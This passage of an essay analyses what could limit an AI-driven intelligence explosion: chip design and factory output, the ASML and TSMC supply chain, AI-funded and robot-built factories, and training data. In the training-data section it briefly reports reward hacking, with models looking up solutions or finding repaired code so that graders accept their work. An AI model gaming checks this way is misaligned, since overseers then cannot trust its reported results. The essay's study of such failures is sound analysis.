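The computing power a factory produces each month is the number of wafers it processes, multiplied by the number of chips on each wafer, the share of chips that work (the yield), and the computing power of each chip.

Smaller circuits leave room for more chips on a wafer, or for more processing units on each chip. Shrinking the matrix unit by 10% frees less than 10% of the chip's area, because memory, connections and other circuits also take up space. If the matrix unit took up 30% of Jalapeño and the vector unit 10%, the AI's changes would have freed about 4% of the chip's area.

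Better chip architecture can achieve more. On three open-weight models, the Jalapeño chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory but did not run their full benchmark suite. The tests used single requests rather than the long sessions typical of agents. Shan and colleagues also think Blackwell is the wrong comparison, because Jalapeño has a newer kind of memory. Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, has that memory too and was reaching customers in August. It delivers 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the GB200, one of the Blackwell chips. It is therefore unclear how much of Jalapeño's advantage came from better design, and even less clear how much AI contributed to that design.

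Performance per watt is also the wrong measure if chip factories, rather than power stations, limit the supply of computing power. Multiplying OpenAI's results by each chip's power rating, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,200 or 1,400 for the Nvidia chips, gives the work done per chip. By this measure, Jalapeño does about 1.1 times as much work as its rival on one of the models and about 0.8 times as much on the other two. A large gain per watt can therefore come with little or no gain per chip. The chips may contain different amounts of silicon, so these ratios don't show which design gets more computing power from a wafer.

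Raising yield, the share of chips that work, can add only a limited amount to a factory's output. If 80% of its chips work, making every chip work would add only 25%. The gain could be smaller because designers often include spare circuits so that a chip with a minor defect remains usable. Factories already use AI to inspect wafers, mostly with image-recognition methods that are more than a decade old. Newer AI might find the causes of defects faster or keep machines running for more of the day, but chipmakers rarely publish figures showing how much it helps.

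Modest gains in all four numbers could together nearly double a factory's output of computing power. This would happen if, for example, chips shrank by 10%, yield rose from 80% to 90%, machines processed 5% more wafers and a better design gave each chip 50% more computing power. But the world's stock of AI computing power has recently been doubling about every nine months anyway. Existing factories would have to keep making gains of this size to change that growth rate for long.

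A factory can also make more AI chips by making fewer other chips. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* notes that the chip is made on the 3-nanometre process that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, also uses for phone and laptop processors. AI companies could outbid phone makers for wafers without any advance in AI, but only until they have most of the capacity.

More chips of one kind would not ease every shortage equally. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that the chip isn't designed for training, so OpenAI still relies heavily on Nvidia and other suppliers. More Jalapeño chips would directly increase the number of AI workers OpenAI can run, but they would add computing power for experiments and training mainly by freeing other chips from handling customers' requests.

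### How far chips could improve

Physical limits allow much larger gains than this. Forethought estimates that the energy efficiency of chips, measured in arithmetic operations per joule, could still improve by about six factors of ten. Current AI chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule. Forethought adopts an Epoch AI estimate that present approaches could improve this about 200-fold, which accounts for about two of the six factors.

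The remaining four come from Landauer's limit, a law of physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. It allows at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one has to erase at least 8 bits, and Forethought assumes about 10 to cover the intermediate steps. The maximum is therefore 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about three million times what chips do now. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle exceed this maximum.

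If performance per watt rose by 49% a year, as performance per dollar has, Forethought's 200-fold improvement would take about 13 years, and a three-million-fold one about 37. The step from GB200 to Vera Rubin was much larger than that trend implies, and three such steps would multiply performance per megawatt by more than 150. But that comparison measures whole systems running language models and includes gains from better memory, so it doesn't show how much of the 200-fold improvement the step accounted for.

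Forethought's definition of chip technology includes research by manufacturers and toolmakers as well as chip designers. Some of the remaining improvement would therefore come from smaller transistors or new materials, which existing factories couldn't produce without new equipment. Nobody has established how much more computing power better design alone could get from existing equipment. Chips designed for one kind of model might be far more efficient, but when software is changing quickly, that kind of model could be obsolete by the time the chips arrive.

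### When a better design would add to the stock

Suppose AI designs a chip that gets 50% more computing power from each wafer, and the chip takes half of all AI chip production from the day it ships. Both assumptions are generous, since production normally builds up slowly. If the world's stock of AI computing power started at 100 units and grew 2.6-fold a year, it would reach about 161 units in six months without the new chip. Switching half of production to the better design would add about 15 units, making the total nearly 10% larger.

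The table shows when that would happen for a design begun in January 2027, assuming the chip is first used 14 months after tape-out, the gap OpenAI plans for Jalapeño.

| Time from initial design to tape-out | Tape-out | First use | Stock nearly 10% larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 months, a conventional pace | October 2028 | December 2029 | June 2030 |
| 9 months, as for Jalapeño | October 2027 | December 2028 | June 2029 |
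| 1 month | February 2027 | April 2028 | October 2028 |

Designs already under way could arrive sooner. OpenAI plans to install the Jalapeño chip in very large numbers, so it could matter during 2027, although each wafer used for it could have gone to another AI chip. On the same schedule, the AMD design with OpenAI's changes would come into use around the start of 2028. But if those changes improved the whole chip by 5% and such chips took half of all production, they could never make the stock of computing power more than 2.5% larger.

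The 14 months after tape-out might also shrink. OpenAI had never made a chip before, and a team that revises a proven design may have less to test. Factories can rush a few wafers ahead of the rest to produce samples sooner, but they can't do this for every wafer.

Even if AI began the one-month design as soon as it took over research, the chip would take 21 months to have a noticeable effect. By then, by Chan and colleagues' figures, progress would already be ten times as fast. In a slower explosion lasting several years, new chips could contribute a great deal.

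Companies can develop several generations of chips at once, so the delay need not limit how often better chips appear. OpenAI is already well into developing a second generation and has begun work on a third. But each generation reflects the abilities of the AI that helped design it. Jalapeño will enter service at the end of 2026 with circuits that GPT-4o improved in 2025. Even if AI designers were improving every month, the chips in use would still have been designed by AI from a year or two earlier.

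## Whether AI could build more chip factories

AI could ease the chip limit by helping to build more factories, as well as by designing better chips. Its earnings could pay for the factories, AI engineers could plan them, and robots might eventually build and run them. The effect of this chip production loop depends on how much production rises and how soon.

### What doubling production would achieve

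Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power starts at 1 unit and grows 2.5-fold a year, close to its recent rate. Factories then add 1.5 units in the first year. If AI immediately doubled their output, they would add 3 units, and the stock would end the year at 4 units instead of 2.5, or 1.6 times as large. The table continues the example, assuming that production stays at twice its normal level and no chips wear out.

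| Years after production doubles | Stock at normal production | Stock at doubled production | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 6.3 | 11.5 | 1.8 times |
| 3 | 15.6 | 30.3 | 1.9 times |
| 5 | 98 | 194 | 2.0 times |

Keeping chip production at twice its normal level would at most double the stock of computing power, however long it lasted. The stock already doubles about every nine months, so each level of computing power would arrive at most nine months sooner. To raise the growth rate for longer, AI would have to keep multiplying production, on top of growth that is already fast.

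The example also leaves out the time it takes to build factories. If new ones took three years, the stock would be 15.6 units when they opened, the same as without them. A year later, four years after AI started the work, it would be 62.5 units instead of 39, which is again 1.6 times as many. If software efficiency tripled every year, it would have risen 81-fold by then.

Extra chips have an advantage over extra AI researchers because they also allow more experiments. In Davidson's example with ρ at −0.2, a fixed stock of chips would limit research to 32 times its starting pace, however many AI researchers were added. If experiment compute grew in line with the stock, a year of normal chip production would raise that limit to 80 times, and a year of doubled production would raise it to 128 times.

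### The supply chain in 2026

AI chips come from a chain of specialised industries. Wafer factories, or fabs, make processors using lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Memory makers produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply a processor with data quickly. Packaging plants join the processor and memory into one unit, which data centres install and power. Expanding one of these industries doesn't help for long if another can't keep up.

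The finest chip patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. In July 2026, ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 standard EUV machines that year, and around 130 immersion machines, which print coarser patterns. It planned to raise both figures by 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 110 EUV and 220 immersion machines a year.

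By October, ASML no longer expected planned supply to meet demand in either year, and some customers wanted to order machines for 2029 and even 2030, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). The planned increases rely on existing buildings, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese-language record of ASML's July call with analysts. Much larger increases may require new buildings. ASML began work on a second large campus in September, and Xinhua's *ASML starts building new manufacturing campus to meet growing demand* (2026) reports that the first phase is expected to be finished in 2029. ASML also sells upgrades that get more output from machines its customers already own. AI might help with these upgrades sooner than with new machines.

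TSMC, the leading manufacturer of AI processors, needs two to three years to build a fab and another one to two years after that. SemiWiki quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying there are "no shortcuts". But TSMC is expanding faster than it ever has. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's October call with investors, counts nearly 25 projects under way. TSMC plans 13 fabs and advanced packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six more plants abroad.

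Some of these projects have quicker schedules than Wei's figures suggest. In October 2026, TSMC announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, Taiwan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, at most 20 months later. It may have started preparing before the announcement. In Arizona, TSMC has finished the building for its second fab but needs until the third quarter of 2027 to install the equipment and start volume production. The company is also converting 5-nanometre equipment in Taiwan to make 3-nanometre chips, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026), which still expected supply to stay tight for three years.

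Memory makers are expanding too, and they need many of the same machines. ASML attributes 75% growth in its memory business to customers increasing production of both HBM and ordinary memory. New generations of memory also have more layers that require EUV or immersion lithography. When ASML can't fill every order, selling machines to memory makers leaves fewer for processor fabs.

TSMC already described packaging capacity as tight in July, though it saw no bottleneck to expanding its capacity in general, according to 金融界's *台积电：人工智能相关需求极其强劲 未来三年资本支出将显著高于过去三年* (2026). Focus Taiwan reports that the company relies on outside packaging firms to raise output. Packages are also getting larger. TSMC's biggest ones in production have five times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once, and it is developing versions with 9 and 14 times that area. If each AI processor takes up more packaging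 capacity, that capacity will have to grow faster than the number of processors.

Electricity leaves more room for growth, at least worldwide. Forethought estimated in early 2025 that AI chips used only 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, so even after five doublings they would use about 3–10% of the same supply. But a data centre needs its power in one place. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the lead time for a new power plant is around one to three years, not counting permit delays.

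The planned 30% increases in lithography are far below the 2.5-fold growth in AI chip sales. The difference comes from better chips and from diverting wafers from other products, but the supply of wafers to divert will run out. If the wafer supply then grew by 30% a year and the computing power of each wafer by 50%, the total computing power produced would not quite double each year. AI might therefore have to speed up factory construction just to keep chip production growing at its recent rate.

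### Paying for chips with AI's earnings

The financial loop, in which AI's earnings pay for chips and chip factories, does not require robots and has already started. TSMC raised its investment budget for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion because of strong demand for AI agents.

If the loop ran on earnings alone, its speed would depend on the return from each chip. Suppose a company owns $100 million of chips that earn $60 million a year after running costs, and it spends all of that on more chips at the same price. The number of chips it owns would grow by 60% a year. For that number to grow 2.5-fold in a year, the chips would have to earn $150 million a year, which is more than their purchase price. Cheaper chips would make this easier, but companies also have salaries to pay, so growth as fast as today's depends heavily on outside investors.

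Investors' money is also limited. Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If that spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach about $2.5 trillion a year three years later, roughly 2% of what the world economy now produces annually. AI that did a large share of the world's work might earn enough to justify this. But a company that kept its best models for its own research would earn nothing from them directly, however fast they were improving.

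Investment in chip factories also grows only gradually. 张 reports that analysts on average expect TSMC to invest $75 billion in 2027, about a fifth more than in 2026. The highest forecast 张 lists is $90 billion. This expected growth is much slower than the growth in AI companies' spending on compute, partly because TSMC makes many chips for other customers. A fab also takes many years to earn back its cost, and a chipmaker that expands too far is left with idle factories if demand falls. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says that customers base their orders for machines largely on how big they expect AI investment to be and how long they expect it to last.

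Until new factories open, some of the extra money raises prices instead of output. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 66.4% in the third quarter. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who say the company is becoming more open about its bargaining power. High profits help pay for expansion and attract competitors, but competitors also have to build factories.

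AI could strengthen the loop by making investors more confident about future demand. If a company could show that AI had taken over its research and was improving every month, chipmakers might commit to factories that now look too risky, though those factories would still take years to open.

### Robots that build factories

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could eventually remove the need for human labour in building and running factories. In the past, a company that kept adding machines ran short of people to operate them. If AI and dexterous robots can do almost all skilled work, they can extract materials, make parts, assemble more robots and build more factories and power plants. Some of those factories would make chips to run more AI, which would control the robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the resulting rapid and sustained rise in the rate of industrial growth an industrial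 explosion.

In one illustration of how fast industry could grow, automated factories can build copies of themselves in two years. If three quarters of the factories do this while the rest make other goods, their number grows by 75% every two years and doubles about every two and a half. The two-year figure is based on high-tech factories such as electric car plants, which usually take one to three years to build. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months.

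In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast the economy could grow if machines replaced all human labour and the economy reinvested its output. The calculation uses US government tables of how much steel, electricity, machinery and other inputs each of 402 industries uses, and of the equipment and buildings each one owns. Physical output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half of its output, doubling would take 20 months.

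Today's economy grows much more slowly because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. The United States therefore consumes about four fifths of what it produces, and most of its investment replaces worn-out equipment. Robots would change this if they were cheap enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a $100,000 robot can do work worth $250,000 a year and costs $25,000 a year to run, so it pays for itself in less than six months. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Most of the difference comes from the robots' prices, since their work is worth about the same. Neither period is a doubling time for the economy, because someone has to build the factories that make the robots.

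Even an industrial explosion that doubled output every year would be slower than the recent growth of AI chips. AI chips can outgrow the rest of the economy while they use a small part of its resources. The first important effect of an industrial explosion would therefore be to keep chip production growing after AI companies had used up the spare wafers, power and money. It could still greatly speed up the building of fabs. If the number of wafers doubled every year and the computing power per wafer rose by 50%, the total computing power of the chips produced would triple annually.

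The start would be slow because hardly any autonomous robots exist and the machine tools for making more are scarce. In Binder's model of the transition, total economic output takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. Under Chan and colleagues' figures for a software intelligence explosion, by contrast, progress becomes ten times as fast within a year and a half. In an explosion that quick, software would change enormously before robots had built many chip factories.

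Later doublings could be faster. Binder's yearly estimate assumes no new technology and uses production methods from 2017, which companies designed around human workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to get cheaper as production grows. The price of solar panels fell by about 20% each time total production doubled, and the same rate would make robots about 97.5% cheaper after a 100,000-fold increase in production. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite fruit flies, which can double their total mass in less than a week, as evidence that much faster growth is physically possible. Fruit flies are complex and copy themselves quickly, but no one knows how to build chip factories by a similar process.

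Growth can speed up even if each turn of the loop takes just as long. If each generation of factories took two years to build, but the first doubled production, the next quadrupled it and the third raised it eightfold, production would be 64 times as high after six years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by Forethought, shows that a mathematical model can reach infinity in finite time only if the time to go round the loop rapidly approaches zero. A minimum construction time therefore rules out that extreme case, but not an industrial explosion.

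Forethought uses the term full-stack intelligence explosion for one that needs AI to improve software, chip technology and chip production together. It would probably start more slowly than an explosion in software alone but could go much further, increasing effective compute by about 23 factors of ten rather than 12. Forethought estimates that chip production on Earth could grow by about five factors of ten, assuming that AI's share of electricity could rise 100-fold, to 10–30%, and that solar power could increase the energy the economy captures 3,000-fold. This 300,000-fold growth would take about 18 years at one doubling a year.

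### Materials, permits and know-how

Raw materials are unlikely to stop the chip production loop early. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that raising the world's energy use 100-fold with solar panels would take 20 billion tons of copper at present rates of use, while known and estimated undiscovered deposits total only about 6.6 billion tons. But they argue that ordinary rock contains vastly more, and that better technology could extract it or reduce the amount needed. Binder adds that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even much costlier minerals would slow growth only slightly. AI's electricity use could also grow many times over before AI needed close to 100 times the world's present energy supply.

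Building could take longer than the estimated doubling times suggest, because those estimates leave out permits. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect governments to relax the rules because slow approval would do serious economic and military harm. Binder argues that if one country banned the robots, another would allow them and take the profits. That argument is weaker for chip factories than for factories in general, because a country that approved every fab immediately would still need EUV machines from ASML, and governments could stop ASML from supplying them.

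Dependence on a few companies matters even where governments are willing to support new fabs. Elon Musk's Terafab project aims to build fabs that make chips for Tesla's cars, SpaceX's spacecraft and humanoid robots. By October, TSMC was in talks with the project about using some of that capacity, and Wei insisted that TSMC would have to operate any plant involved. Wei has a commercial reason to tell a possible rival that there are no shortcuts, but the talks suggest that money alone may not be enough to make advanced chips.

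Much of what is missing is tacit knowledge, which skilled people have but have never written down. Transformer reports an example from Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI. He imagines that every TSMC employee wears a camera, narrates the job and answers questions whenever the AI has trouble. Reed suspects that AI developers would need months of these recordings just to begin, that their first attempt to train on them would fail, and that learning how to use this new kind of data would take still longer. He expects many such delays to lengthen an AI takeoff by several years.

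Davidson is more optimistic because he expects AI to become far more sample-efficient. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, so he reasons that an AI that learned as efficiently could acquire most skills in digital environments and then need only a little data from the physical world. But millions of people can teach driving, and learners get immediate feedback. In a fab, a wafer passes through many steps before anyone can test the finished chips, so a mistake may take weeks to show up. Better sample efficiency would reduce the number of attempts AI needed, but it wouldn't shorten the time needed to finish each wafer.

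AI could also help TSMC without first learning everything the company knows. It could schedule construction, look for faults and advise engineers, who would keep doing the work it couldn't. TSMC is already setting up advanced production in Arizona and Japan, so its knowledge can move to new sites when it runs them itself. AI's help would make expansion easier, but the pace would still depend partly on how many experienced people TSMC and its suppliers had.

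Binder argues that if machines could do all but one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take over the remaining one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. This works if most people can learn the remaining task quickly. If the task is diagnosing faults in an EUV machine or raising the yield of a new manufacturing process, workers from other industries would need years of training.

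## Where training data better than human work could come from

More chips would let AI researchers run more experiments, but would not by themselves provide better training data. At present, that data comes from people. To surpass people at research, AI will have to produce its own training data, and how much data limits its progress depends on how hard that is.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

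In Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks, Tom Davidson distinguishes three kinds of shortage. A company lacks quantity if it needs more of the data it already has, such as coding tasks of the same difficulty. It lacks quality if its examples of the right skill are mediocre. It lacks coverage if nothing in the data shows the skill. For example, finished financial spreadsheets don't show how an analyst builds one.

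Companies can't multiply the text in their training runs many more times, because the supply is running short. *A Stargate for Data*, an essay on data collection, puts the useful public supply at about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Leading models already train on tens to hundreds of trillions, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in *The data black hole at the center of AI*.

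Davidson doesn't expect this to hold back a software intelligence explosion. Better software reaches the same capability with less compute and data, and researchers can use the same data in every experiment. A company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't keep multiplying the data in each training run anyway. It could also get much more feedback from existing practice tasks by scoring the intermediate steps, since a model now often takes hundreds or thousands of steps before it receives a score, though a company can make that change only once.

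Public tests of AI on realistic tasks cover some kinds of work far better than others. Mercor, which supplies AI companies with the work of human experts, looked for these tests in *A benchmark map of the US economy*. It found that only 208 of 923 US occupations include a task with at least five test questions. The tests reach 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. The map is a rough guide to which tasks models can train on, because tests are not training data and AI companies have private collections.

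### How companies get data now

AI companies began with text from the internet, which they improve by filtering out poor pages and producing variations on good ones. They also license private collections, and Anthropic has scanned books.

AI developers pay experts to demonstrate skills that are poorly represented on the internet. OpenAI reportedly hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at around $150 an hour, to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Mercor, which supplies such experts, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese account of a report by The Information. About 91% of that came from AI developers, and Mercor paid about two thirds of its revenue to its experts. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody (2026), says in *Organizing human intelligence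 for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve. He has a commercial reason to say so, but his customers' spending so far supports the claim.

The third source is reinforcement learning on practice tasks. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for Epoch AI's newsletter. In a typical coding task, the model gets a real software project with a bug, and the grader runs tests to check whether the model has fixed it. Other tasks take place in copies of familiar products, such as a spreadsheet program or a holiday-rental website.

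A single task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. One supplier estimates that training on one task uses about $2,400 of compute, so training on a cheap task that doesn't improve the model can waste more than the task's price. Several interviewees said the hardest part was producing more tasks without lowering their quality.

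*A Stargate for Data* puts spending on outside data suppliers at roughly $7 billion a year and predicts more than $100 billion by 2030, which would mean doubling about every year. AI companies also make data themselves, which takes around 20% of their compute, according to guesses reported by Transformer. Barber and Denain expect OpenAI's research compute to cost about $19 billion in 2026, and 20% of that would be nearly $4 billion.

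All these methods draw on human skill. Filtering finds the best of what people have written, experts demonstrate what they can do, and coding tasks have a model reproduce software that programmers have already built. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the effort to the expert systems of an earlier era, when companies paid experts to turn their reasoning into rules. Companies now pay experts for thousands of examples of that reasoning. The methods can therefore raise the quality of data only as far as the human-quality ceiling, and in many fields they have brought it close. People can already get a little beyond the ceiling by setting tasks whose results they can check but couldn't produce themselves.

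### Making data that people could not

When a program can check a model's answers, reinforcement learning can make the model better than the people whose work it learned from, because some of its successful attempts may be better than anything a person has written.

The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, 128 attempts give it a 92% chance of solving it at least once. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is about 1%, and the model will usually learn nothing. Companies therefore look for problems slightly too hard for a model to solve reliably and replace them as it improves. One person told Barber and Denain that a task might be ready to discard once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

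*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model in this way on mathematics and coding, without first showing it worked solutions by people. The model's score on a demanding American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%. But *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that, although trained models did better than the original models with one attempt at each problem, the originals solved more problems with hundreds of attempts. Reinforcement learning had mostly made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach.

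In April 2025, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* reported no sign that reinforcement learning was taking language models far beyond human ability, as it had taken AlphaGo in the board game Go. Such a sign has since appeared in mathematics. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In November, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, about paths along the edges of many-sided shapes. Sophie Huiberts (2026) reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the disproof passed Lean, a program that checks proofs.

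These proofs go beyond earlier human work, because mathematicians had tried for decades to settle both questions. They are strong evidence that AI can surpass human work where results can be checked decisively. They don't show how much of the models' ability came from practice and how much from the large existing human literature on mathematics.

Searching for answers that a program accepts goes wrong when the program accepts bad ones. Models have looked up solutions or found the repaired software in a later version of the same project. Barber and Denain's interviewees named this cheating, known as reward hacking, as a top concern, and one said that preventing it takes many rounds of correction.

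With self-play, nobody has to write the problems. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so its opponent was always as strong as it was. It started with random moves. At each turn it searched possible continuations and found a better move than its neural network would have picked without searching. Training then taught the network to predict those better moves and the winner of each game, so the next search began with better guesses. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours.

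A chess program can play a game in moments, and the rules determine who won. Driving has neither advantage. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found that self-driving cars followed a similar path of development but took decades, because safety and practical problems limited how fast each version could learn. AI research is in between. Some experiments finish quickly, but there are no rules that determine which of two research plans was better.

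Language models can follow a similar cycle, with longer thinking in place of looking ahead. A model that spends an hour on a problem, compares several drafts and checks its steps may write a better solution than it could in a minute. Its successor trains on such solutions until it can produce them quickly, and the cycle repeats with the successor spending an hour on each problem. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification.

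DeepSeek's results support the distillation half. A mid-sized model trained on R1's worked solutions scored 73% on the same competition, while a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning scored 47%. But R1 was much larger than the model trained on its solutions, so the result doesn't show that a model can keep improving itself this way.

Longer thinking also uses chips that could run experiments. If each demonstration takes 100 times as much compute as an ordinary answer, a million demonstrations take as much as 100 million ordinary answers. 80,000 Hours argues that the world has enough chips to let models think for a minute, but too few for 10 or 100 minutes on everyday requests, so the gains from longer thinking may not continue. This is less of a problem for training data, because the company has to generate each demonstration only once. Epoch AI also notes that the cost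 of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly.

A more basic difficulty is that thinking can't supply a fact the model has no way to discover, and any mistake the model leaves undetected will pass into the training data for its successor. Models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output get worse, as rare cases disappear from the data. Davidson notes that, with current methods, training on purely AI-made data often works less well than training on a mixture that includes some human work.

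All this practice uses up tasks. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* points out that hand-written tests of AI agents contain a few dozen to a few hundred tasks, far too few for reinforcement learning, so AI will have to write most of the training tasks. Some hard problems are easy to write. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors, or delete part of a working program and ask a model to restore it.

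In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model write small programming puzzles and solve them, while a computer ran the code to check the answers. The model was rewarded more for writing puzzles it rarely solved, and not at all for those it always or never solved. It outperformed comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. But it had learned to read and program from human text before the experiment began.

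Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that tasks produced in bulk by automatic methods are less varied than hand-made ones, and that models learn less from them. Mechanize has an interest in this claim because it sells hand-made tasks, but one of Barber and Denain's interviewees also complained that AI-written copies of websites are often too faulty to be useful. A task can also be hard without being worth learning. A model would learn little about how to improve AI from factoring enormous numbers, and choosing more useful tasks takes judgement.

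### Work that no program can grade

To train that judgement, a company must be able to score it. *The Training Grounds* (2026) describes several ways to score a model's work. The table lists four of them with their main weaknesses.

| Check | Suitable work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with a known answer | Problems with one right answer | Somebody has to know the answer |
| Run the code | Programs | Tests miss faults that nobody anticipated |
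| Score against a checklist | Research reports | A report can satisfy every item and reach the wrong conclusion |
| Ask another AI model | Open-ended writing and analysis | The model learns what the judge likes |

This problem occurs even in programming, where checks work well. Reed (2026) notes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that software maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular coding test. A model can therefore raise its score without producing more usable code. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people target it.

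Research taste, the ability to choose problems and experiments that turn out to matter, is much harder to score. The natural way to check a choice is to carry out the research, but that may take months, and the result still depends partly on luck. Suppose a model learns by trying 128 choices on each of 10,000 research problems, and testing one choice takes 100 chips for a day. A company with 50,000 chips for experiments would need seven years. If each test took only one chip for a day, the company would need less than four weeks. But the model would then learn what works in tiny tests, and the value of some important improvements is visible only in large training runs.

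Records of past research let a company check a model's predictions without running a new experiment. The company can show the model the proposal for an old experiment and ask it to predict the result, which is already known. AI can predict in some situations which research ideas will work, which suggests that it could learn a good deal this way. But the records cover only ideas that somebody thought worth trying, so they are a poor guide to very unusual ones.

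Davidson is fairly optimistic about the rest of AI research because it happens inside the company. Staff can see where an AI researcher fails, write demonstrations and tests for that weakness, and try again the same week. Human experts can help until AI surpasses them. A company training an AI surgeon or diplomat would not have this kind of access.

### New methods without a human literature

Success at research would create another shortage of training data. Today's models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that explain or use it. If AI invents a replacement, nobody will have written anything about it. Davidson calls the resulting loss of ability a paradigm tax.

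He expects it to matter most early in a software intelligence explosion. When AI first contributes as much to research as a company's human staff, it will probably do so because it is numerous, fast and extremely well read, while still needing far more examples than a person to learn something new. It could therefore be worse than people at using the methods it invents, even if it matches them at using older ones. Reading a paper that describes a new method wouldn't be enough to master it, since even human inventors start with a partial understanding of their own ideas. Physicists, for example, understand general relativity far better now than Einstein did in 1917.

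The company could have AI write the missing tutorials, programs and exercises, or it could pass over promising methods that its AI researchers don't understand well. Either choice slows progress. Suppose a new design makes AI researchers 30% less productive until they have practised with it. If research speed is proportional to effort, the next doubling of software efficiency would take 43% longer.

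The size of this tax depends on sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood. A model trained on 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens has seen 50,000 to 500,000 times as many. Sights and sounds would add greatly to the human total, but people who are blind or deaf receive much less of this information and are just as intelligent.

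Evolution might have given people a head start equivalent to a model's early training. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store what a leading model learns, and that an educated person still learns a new programming language without a hundred teachers.

Larger models need less data, but not by nearly enough. In DeepMind's well-known formula from 2022, a model's prediction error is:

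error = e + a/N^0.34 + b/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the number of tokens in its training data, and e, a and b are constants. At the best balance of model size and data, the model-size term is about 0.8 times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the model-size term, so the data term could grow to 1.8 times its size without changing the error. That would cut the data needed by a factor of eight to nine, which Patel rounds to ten. People are thousands to millions of times more data-efficient, so matching them would take a different way of learning.

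Nobody has shown that AI is making much progress towards learning from fewer examples. Patel suspects that most recent gains came from better and broader data, and Reed agrees. Davidson says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved. But human brains prove that efficient learning is possible. Davidson thinks AI researchers could achieve it by finding better training methods or an entirely new approach, making better use of synthetic data, or extending in-context learning, in which a finished model learns from material it is given. In-context learning already needs far fewer examples than training does, although it works less well over long periods.

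If one of these approaches succeeded, the tax would largely disappear. An AI researcher could read a single description of a new method, practise it in thousands of copies at once and share the results, whereas every human researcher has to learn it separately.

### Whether the slowdown would stay constant

Davidson claims that these shortages would slow every step by about the same proportion. He explains in a footnote to Forethought's essay that no step above the ceiling can draw on a stock of better human data, so the shortages should slow later steps no more than earlier ones. He would be surprised if they made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

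In the Jones equation, a constant handicap lowers δ and leaves r unchanged, so progress can still speed up. But the handicap may not be constant. Davidson shows only that each step loses the same help from human data, and the effort of replacing that help could change from step to step.

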